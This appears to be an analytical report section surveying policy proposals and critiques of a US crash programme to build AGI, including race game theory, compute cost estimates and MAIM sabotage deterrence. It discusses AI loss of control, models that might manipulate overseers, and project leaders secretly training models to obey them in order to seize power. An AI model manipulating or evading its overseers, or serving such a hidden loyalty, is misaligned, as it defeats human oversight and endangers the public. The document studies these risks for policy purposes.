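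Harris and Harris would also exempt project sites from environmental review, power them with gas turbines and limit lawsuits that could delay them. They justify the limits on lawsuits partly by saying that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to tie up building projects in court. That is a serious accusation to base on accounts from former security personnel, especially since the limits would also apply to neighbors with ordinary objections to a power plant.

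The most aggressive part of the plan is sabotage. They propose that the United States first slow China's progress, then secure its own labs, and only then speed up its own work. Every operator they interviewed thought that defence alone would fail, so the project would run offensive operations from the start. They accept that this could cause escalation, but argue that China would eventually attack any American effort that came close to superintelligence, including a private one. If they are right, leaving the work to companies would not avoid the danger, but attacking first might not reduce it either.

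Their evidence that China is already racing is weaker than their evidence about security. They rely heavily on a Bank of China announcement of a one trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion. At market exchange rates it was $137 billion. The higher figure adjusts for lower prices in China, which makes sense for labour and construction but much less for imported chips. Either way, general spending on AI infrastructure is poor evidence of a race to AGI.

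### Who could stop a training run

Harris and Harris take loss of control more seriously than the commission did. They discussed it with twelve current or former lab researchers, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligence ranged from 10% to 80%. They want several leaders, each representing a different concern such as security or control, to approve major training runs. A senior official for AI control would report directly to the head of the project, and nobody would be allowed to use a highly persuasive model alone. Overseers would speak directly to researchers, because many lab employees and officials complained that company policy teams filter what the government hears.

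Much of the planning is still a list of questions. For example, Harris and Harris ask how many people should have to approve a major decision but do not give a number. They also want Congress to provide money that doesn't expire at the end of the year, and they acknowledge that Congress would give up some control over the budget by doing so.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a much more detailed set of rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She sets out three priorities, though her abstract mentions four. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, remain able to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists. She also proposes seven safety features, most of which would restore safety or oversight norms that a crash programme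 might drop.

The strongest of the seven is a set of rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and a board would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line by pulling a cord. A spy could abuse the rules to stop work for no reason, but the need for senior approval after an hour or so would limit the damage.

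The project would also stop automatically before and after the main phase of training, before anyone inside the project used the model, and before the model got access to more data or systems. At each stop, the technical team would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

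This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under these rules, Aschenbrenner's imagined commander, with ambiguous test results and a Chinese rival close behind, could not go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system far more capable than today's, so pauses are likely. A crash programme that followed her rules strictly might therefore be unable to keep up its pace.

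To limit surprises, technical teams would also report on their models every quarter, each time effective compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings to the president, like the government's CRITIC system for intelligence, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. The project would also need a plan for automated research, with a cap on how much AI could speed it up. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead depends on a tenfold speed-up, so a strict cap could prevent the intelligence explosion that he expected the United States to win.

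Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian oversight board with the legal power to refuse permission for training or internal use. Her model for appointments is the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, though that board can only make recommendations. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. She contrasts her proposed board with the committee that advised on the atomic bomb in 1945. That committee's four scientific advisers were not members and had no binding vote.

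A board like this could still fail. She explains who would appoint its members but not who could dismiss them, and a president who badly wanted to beat China would have reason to replace members who kept voting no. She would also choose members for their knowledge of catastrophic risks from AI. Supporters of a faster programme might say that this decides the outcome in advance, because people who study these risks tend to be more worried about them. She replies that many machine-learning researchers have never heard of the basic concepts of AI risk, so a good publication record is not enough.

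An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, although no reliable method exists. Staff who disagreed with a technical decision could take it to an independent panel anonymously, through a representative.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an office to judge how close China is to AGI, separate from the people building AGI so that they could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The office would also plan for crises such as stolen weights, a nuclear threat from a rival, or an attempted coup from inside the project. If the project paused because of a serious danger, the government would tell China, share evidence if it could, and seek a treaty.

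Such a treaty would need a way to detect violations, so the last of the seven features is a laboratory to develop verification technology, such as chips that block prohibited computations. Because the laboratory could work outside the project's secrecy and with other countries, it would do more for openness than any other part of the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification in 1988, when they were still rivals, by jointly testing ways of measuring nuclear explosions.

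### An open programme modelled on Apollo

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes dropping most of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think the Apollo programme is a better model because it was public and civilian-led and produced technology that both companies and the armed forces could use.

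Their case depends on AGI being a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, rather than a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest simply by existing. If so, a country gains more from using AGI widely than from having it a few months early. Secrecy would hinder that wider use and reduce public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its association with nuclear weapons and the fear of radiation still slowed its adoption. They add that China might win a contest to build the most power plants and data centres.

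Chessen and Martell give the programme seven objectives. It would spread AI through the economy, with advisers for small businesses modelled on those who help farmers, and develop civilian uses in education, health care, government and cyber defence. It would fund research that companies neglect, including alternatives to today's dominant AI designs, and work on safety and security. It would also collect data on how experts solve real problems, expand energy production, and use diplomacy to prevent a military race with China.

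This plan keeps openness norms and adds money for safety research, but it has nothing like a board that can stop a training run. Whether it is better than the Harrises' plan depends mostly on what AGI can do. If a short lead would give one country a decisive advantage, sharing research openly could give a rival that advantage. Chessen and Martell reply that the knowledge has already spread too far to be kept secret, although they want to protect the most expensive models from theft.

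The Apollo comparison also has a weakness. Apollo was a race against a rival superpower too, and it had the single, easily checked goal of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back before the end of the 1960s. The plan has seven broad objectives and no deadline, which makes its managers much less likely to be reckless but also means it is hardly a crash programme. Many of its objectives would be worth pursuing even if AGI never arrived. Its emphasis on everyday use is a lot like that of China's AI Plus initiative.

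### One project or several

Any centralised plan, secret or open, would concentrate a great deal of power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether the benefits would justify this. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and says that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

The most obvious benefit of merging American companies' AGI efforts is that the companies would stop racing one another. Regulation could achieve some of this without a merger, and competition has some safety benefits, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

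The effect of a single government project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling every American company's chips could speed up the work and give the United States a longer lead, which would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop, even with a comfortable lead.

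Forethought is more optimistic than Harris and Harris about protecting several labs at once. A single project has fewer systems to defend, but it is a more valuable target. The government could also give several companies the same protection or make them pay for it. Forethought says its authors are not security experts and lists this as one way they might be wrong.

Their main worry is that a few people could use the project to seize power. The leaders of the only AGI project could secretly train its models to obey them rather than the law. With no other company at the frontier, few outsiders would have the skill to discover this. If the government then used those models to run its agencies or its weapons, the leaders could take control without the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers. The president might be one of the plotters, since a single project would work closely with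 the White House. Harris and Harris share this concern and point out that private labs have the same problem, because automated research could leave a handful of people, or even one, in charge of a company's most advanced work.

A well-designed project could reduce the danger. For example, it might only train base models and test their safety, while competing companies adapted the models and sold access to them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the government would have to choose to keep these rules, and a project with enough power could ignore them. A company that hoards its best model or abuses its customers can lose business to a competitor, and that check would disappear along with the competitors. Harris and Harris suggest learning from the nuclear chain of command, but they recognize that the comparison is limited. A person in charge of a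 superintelligence could ask it for almost anything, whereas controlling a nuclear weapon involves deciding little more than whether to launch it and at what target.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AGI development would probably do more harm than good, partly because it believes the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, the bottom of the range that Harris and Harris heard from lab researchers. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 50% could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a single authority that could halt all development. Each additional project is another group that could lose control of its system and that would have to agree to a pause.

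Some options fall between a single project and an unregulated race. Several companies could keep developing models, but a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable one. The leading company might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead. This would make a coup harder, but would also put powerful weights in more places where spies could steal them.

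Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government can also work closely with several contractors, as it does for other weapons and equipment.

Another way to limit one president's power would be to share the project with other governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how such a collaboration might work. One model it discusses is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

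### What the money would buy

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, according to Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI. They put NASA spending at the height of the Apollo programme at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Chessen and Martell give about 0.4% for both programmes. The Apollo figures may differ partly because Berg and Ho count NASA's whole budget.

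Berg and Ho calculate how large a training run the bigger sum could pay for. They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and that 80% of it goes on hardware. In 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips bought about 22 billion operations per second. If chips improve by 30% a year, three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or about four times the first year's. The total is

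0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

The project then trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations. The result is

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so this run would be almost 6,000 times as large. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would pay for half as much. Berg and Ho also made an estimate that assumes the government takes over most of the AI chips Nvidia is likely to have sold in the United States. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate is between the results of the two methods, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the previous trend.

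They consider this possible but not likely, and the physical obstacles look larger now than in their study. Even Colossus 2 had the equivalent of only about 1.2 million H100s in November 2026. Putting 27 million in one place a year later would take more than twenty times as many.

Electricity supply is another difficulty. Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would use 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, and think that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But their estimate seems to assume that chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed use only 40% of their full power. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity, and at full power the site would need about 18 gigawatts. Harris and Harris thought that 3 to 5 gigawatts was feasible at one site if the government ignored carbon emissions, although Energy Department officials had told them that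 1 gigawatt was the limit for the next couple of years. Spreading the training across several sites could avoid this problem, but intelligence specialists warned the Harrises that the links between the sites would be too easy to attack.

Private companies already spend far more than either historical programme would cost today:

| | Share of GDP | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
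| NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, plans for 2026 | about 2.1% | $650 billion |

The last row uses the GDP of about $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply. Not all of the companies' spending is in the United States, but their total is far larger than a year of an Apollo-sized budget. Three years of such a budget would come to $732 billion, about an eighth more than these four companies planned to spend in 2026.

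The government could add more by pooling existing chips than by spending more on new ones. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, and would bring progress forward by about a year even without other help. But companies use many of those chips to serve customers, who would lose access to them for the 100 days of training. Very large training runs also need months of smaller experiments first, and more chips would not necessarily shorten that work.

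The stronger case for public money is that companies have little reason to pay for some of what a safe project would need. A company that spends two years securing its buildings against spies may fall behind one that does not, and customers will not pay extra for research on controlling a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Harris and Harris therefore suggest splitting the costs. Investors would keep funding more capable models and would profit from those the project could sell securely, while the government would pay for security, control research and oversight. The government could fund all three at several competing labs without merging them. A merger would also allow a single rule for when to pause that no competitor could gain by breaking, which funding alone could not provide.

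## Arguments that a crash programme would backfire

Merging the American labs would stop them from racing one another, but it would not restrain China. Since late 2024, several researchers have argued that a crash programme to build superintelligence would leave the United States in more danger, and that its supporters' own assumptions imply this.

### The premises of The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman had already criticised Aschenbrenner for treating AI as a matter of national survival. Here they accept that framing for the sake of argument and ask what follows from it.

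The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it. Military power would have to jump so suddenly that rivals could not keep up or intervene in time, and the new capabilities would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. A government that saw no decisive advantage in superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

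The argument therefore covers only superintelligence, not the kind of AGI that Chessen and Martell expect, which would be valuable mainly through wide use. Katzke and Futerman also do not object to keeping a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the US government's main aim in 2024.

Katzke and Futerman first warn of war. Futerman had already argued that a nuclear power would have a motive to strike before a rival's superintelligence could disarm it. He and Katzke add that China could stop short of all-out nuclear war and instead hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk its own cities over a limited attack. They cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which trailing states regularly attacked the leader. American statements could also alarm China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October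 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

- China might not notice how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give a project of this size away.
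- China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no American lead to spend on safety.

A crash programme produces no lasting lead if China can steal the model weights, but protecting them from theft gives China more reason to attack.

Their answer about an unaware China is too hasty. An American government might want to start precisely because China was still unaware, hoping to finish before that changed. Kuiken's advice to assume that China will surprise the United States also supports starting early. But an enormous American project would very likely alert China, so this plan works only if the project can finish before China has time to react.

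The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system able to overwhelm every army in the world could also overwhelm the government that built it. It could get that far ahead of other AI systems only if progress were extremely fast, which would leave people very little time to work out how to control it. A race would also draw researchers and chips away from that work. The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood is less certain because automated researchers could also speed up work on control.

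The third danger is to democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman agree with the advocates that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that the United States would still be a democracy after winning. The few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country as well as over China, and a race would force them to work quickly and in secret. Forethought has the same worry about any single project. This danger weakens the case for racing, but it does not make an American victory as bad as a Chinese one, since a country with courts and elections has at least some chance of constraining the people who control the superintelligence.

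### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Someone could accept all three dangers and still think a race is unavoidable. People who think so usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this a central tenet of the case for racing.

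Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

A simple game with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it wins and gets 4, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2 on average. But any race, even with one racer, ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case both get −16 instead.

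Against a rival that is holding back, racing is worth

4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p.

Holding back is worth 3, so racing is better only if p is below 5%. Against a rival that is racing, joining is worth 2 − 18p and staying out is worth −16p. Joining is always better, because the danger exists either way and staying out only gives up the chance of winning.

| Value to one state | No risk | p = 2% | p = 10% |
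|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.64 | 0.2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | −0.32 | −1.6 |

At 2% this is a prisoner's dilemma, but at 10% it is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone. Which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

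A state can have good reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will. When p is 10%, it does better to hold back if it thinks the other is at least 65% likely to do the same. When p is 20%, 35% is enough. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse a race would be, the less certain each side has to be about the other. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, so a state should hold back if there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will. Cooperation looks easy here mostly because they assumed that winning a race would be worth so little.

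The invented game also treats two racers as no more dangerous than one. Their case would be stronger if a second racer added to the danger. If one racer created a 10% chance of catastrophe and two created more than 20%, a state would do better to stay out even after its rival had started.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another objection to the prisoner's dilemma, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the textbook game, the two sides choose independently, so neither can provoke the other. But governments watch each other for years, and an American crash programme would give Beijing strong evidence that the United States did not intend to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to adopt a moratorium on superintelligence.

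### How competition erodes safety

The probability of catastrophe was fixed in that game, but competition itself may raise it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could happen.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

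If every team knows the others' capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The runner-up will do this if it hates losing enough to accept the extra risk. The leader therefore settles on a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, or on complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would be 30% safe at full enmity (e = 1) and 60% safe at half enmity (e = 0.5).

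This partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead. But lower enmity has the same effect as a larger lead, and a national programme meant to defeat China would probably increase enmity.

Having fewer teams also makes the race safer in most cases, which is an argument for merging labs, but greater enmity can nearly cancel out the benefit. With μ at 2 and capabilities public, the formulas give a 45% risk of disaster for five teams at half enmity and 42% for two teams at full enmity. If enmity stayed at half, merging the five teams into two would reduce the risk to 23%.

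The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams at full enmity, again with μ at 2, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows even its own. At half enmity the figures are 23%, 19% and zero. A team has more reason to cut corners on safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety gains a team a lot. At half enmity and with μ at 1, the risk is 42% with public capabilities and 56% with private ones.

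This does not amount to a case for wartime secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which could let teams agree to be safer than they would be on their own. Their model also leaves out war and the option to stop racing. Every team competes, one wins, and all that matters is how careful the winner was. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), as its title indicates, adds experimental evidence that a team's position in the race affects how much risk it takes.

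### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project because it assumes that China would wait for the result without interfering. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time.

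*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has obtained through the Defense Production Act. Satellites could see it, missiles could reach it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would be at the United States' mercy if the Americans built superintelligence and kept control of it, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost control. Beijing would therefore have a reason to disable the project either way. The paper argues that loss of control is the likely result of fully automated AI research at top speed.

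They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already exists. A state that feared a rival's project could start by spying on the developers' messages and devices. Next it might secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, then openly hack a data centre or its power plant, and then bomb them. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

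They recommend keeping both countries vulnerable and making the standoff more predictable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how. They would build data centres far from cities, develop cyberattacks so that they did not need missiles, and agree not to fortify their sites. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying, would help them tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

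Hendrycks and colleagues propose almost the opposite of the Harrises' plan to sabotage China's work and lock down America's. They would protect AI companies against well-financed terrorists but not against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, because a project that no rival could sabotage would upset the balance. They do not want a permanent halt. In their best case, both countries get rich from ordinary AI, relations improve, and several governments together supervise a slow, cautious approach to superintelligence.

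### Doubts about detection, red lines and escalation

A threat of sabotage can deter a government only if that government knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could react, since an intelligence explosion might then be too fast to stop. A country could also approach the line in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Developments since then fit this second worry, as AI has taken over a growing share of the leading labs' research with no obvious moment when a rival could have said they had gone too far.

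Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most forecasts have an intelligence explosion taking months or years, which is long enough to interrupt it. They also argued that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. But the automation of a lab's research happens out of sight, unlike a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid.

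Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on this problem. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and cannot be photographed. DeepSeek's model of January 2025 surprised officials in Washington for this reason. Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a real project until it was too late. Each side would also know that the other was uncertain and might strike early, which would give both a reason to strike even earlier.

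Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but MIRI points out that the plan for getting them is circular. Under the plan, states would obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet they cannot tell which projects are dangerous without inspections.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A lab can recover from a corrupted training run by going back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped either. If the prize is world dominance, the threat of delay may not deter a rival, and a government would then have to threaten much more than the rival's data centres.

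Iskander Rehman of RAND and two colleagues went further, arguing that a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing as a state that suffers it, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat of sabotage would still force the racing state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If it continued anyway, other states would at least know its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that deterrence would only slow a race, not create the stable standoff described in the original paper.

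It is also unclear whether any government would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. People also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when they would have made strategic sense. North Korea, for example, bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

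Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. They consider a bid for total dominance an act of war in itself, and they see sabotaging such a bid as self-defence. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

These doubts also weaken *The Manhattan Trap*. If China would not attack an American data centre, a crash programme is less likely to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might then fortify its AI sites, hide its progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible. But it would require the secrecy that Katzke and Futerman think is impossible on this scale.

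### The triple risk of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), published in October, argues against racing on grounds that depend less on a Chinese attack. The three risks are losing the race, war, and loss of control.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and the risk that the United States would lose is easy to overlook. Critics of a crash programme see no sign that China is yet set on such a race, which is consistent with most of the public evidence. If the United States provoked China into racing, it could lose a race that might otherwise not take place. China's shortage of chips makes an early American defeat unlikely, but the shortage would matter less in a race that lasted into the 2030s.

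They doubt that either country would deliberately attack the other's AI programme, because leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, cyberattacks might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They accept that this could change if a rival was visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

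They worry at least as much about war by miscalculation. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might let AI systems decide when to launch nuclear weapons, a step for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missiles, so each side might believe it would win a war. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces most advanced chips, more likely to lead to war. James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, but they reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack.

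Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst of the three. They argue that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so the least cautious developer may build it first. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since an AI system could seek power without getting it.

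Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down for safety. They say he had to assume either that China would not attack first and would then accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm China without intolerable losses. He also assumed that American leaders would use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment.

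Their main recommendation is to do more safety research and share the results, including with rivals, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, American officials told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing safety research requires much less trust than a treaty, because a country that shares a safety method benefits even if its rival keeps racing.

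Safety research could, however, make restraint harder to sustain. In the invented game, a discovery that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2% would turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been holding back would both start to race, and their payoffs would fall from 3 each to 1.64. If the two were already racing, their payoffs would rise from 0.2 each to 1.64. Sharing safety research is therefore clearly a good idea if a race is already under way, but countries that are still holding back would also need a way to keep their agreement once racing looked safer.

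### Verification, cheating and the cost of losing

Aschenbrenner rejected a treaty because he expected cheating, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is nearly as sceptical about voluntary pauses. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing development.

Katzke and Futerman's reply draws on research into why arms control is rare. The usual obstacle is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Agreements work best for technologies that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian ones and that are not widely used in the economy. AI as a whole meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on what it produced.

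The argument that an agreement to limit AI could be monitored was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The companies that run the largest data centres also sell AI to the public, and they can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a more powerful model. Satellite images can show how big the Colossus 2 data centre is, but not what its chips are doing. An agreement would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside commercial sites. The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI face the same difficulty. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheaper or more dispersed training would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, so even a successful agreement might only delay it.

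Cheating is a smaller problem in a trust dilemma, because a government that believes a race is too dangerous does not want to cheat. But in the game, leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would break an agreement that leaders who put it at 20% would keep. Estimates differ by more than that even among the lab researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" does not suggest that he is worried about a race ending in catastrophe for both sides. Xi has mentioned loss of control, but he has not said how likely he thinks it is. Each government would need to know what the other was building and also that the other was afraid of the technology.

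The advocates' best argument is about the cost of losing, and Katzke and Futerman give an example of it themselves. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building it is the smaller risk. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Both papers contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton's attitude to the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues say Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than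 to risk ending humanity.

In the same example, an agreement would have to cut the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10% before American leaders who reasoned this way would do better to hold back.

The invented game gives a similar result. Suppose that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe, with a value of −16 instead of 0, and that two racers are equally likely to win. Racing against a restrained rival is still worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, so restraint remains stable above that. But it becomes much more fragile, because with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state would have to be 90% sure that its rival was holding back, instead of about 65%. Chinese leaders who feared American dominance as much would need to be equally sure of American restraint, and American calls for a Manhattan Project make that harder.

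## The Genesis Mission and federal race policy, 2025-2026

President Trump has officially compared his AI policy to the Manhattan Project, but the programme he launched with that comparison, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to scientific research rather than trying to build AGI. Private companies are still doing that work, and the federal government has mostly helped them by removing rules. Since June 2026 it has also asked them to accept some voluntary checks.

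As Gibbons notes, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, the site of the wartime uranium plants.

### What the Genesis order requires

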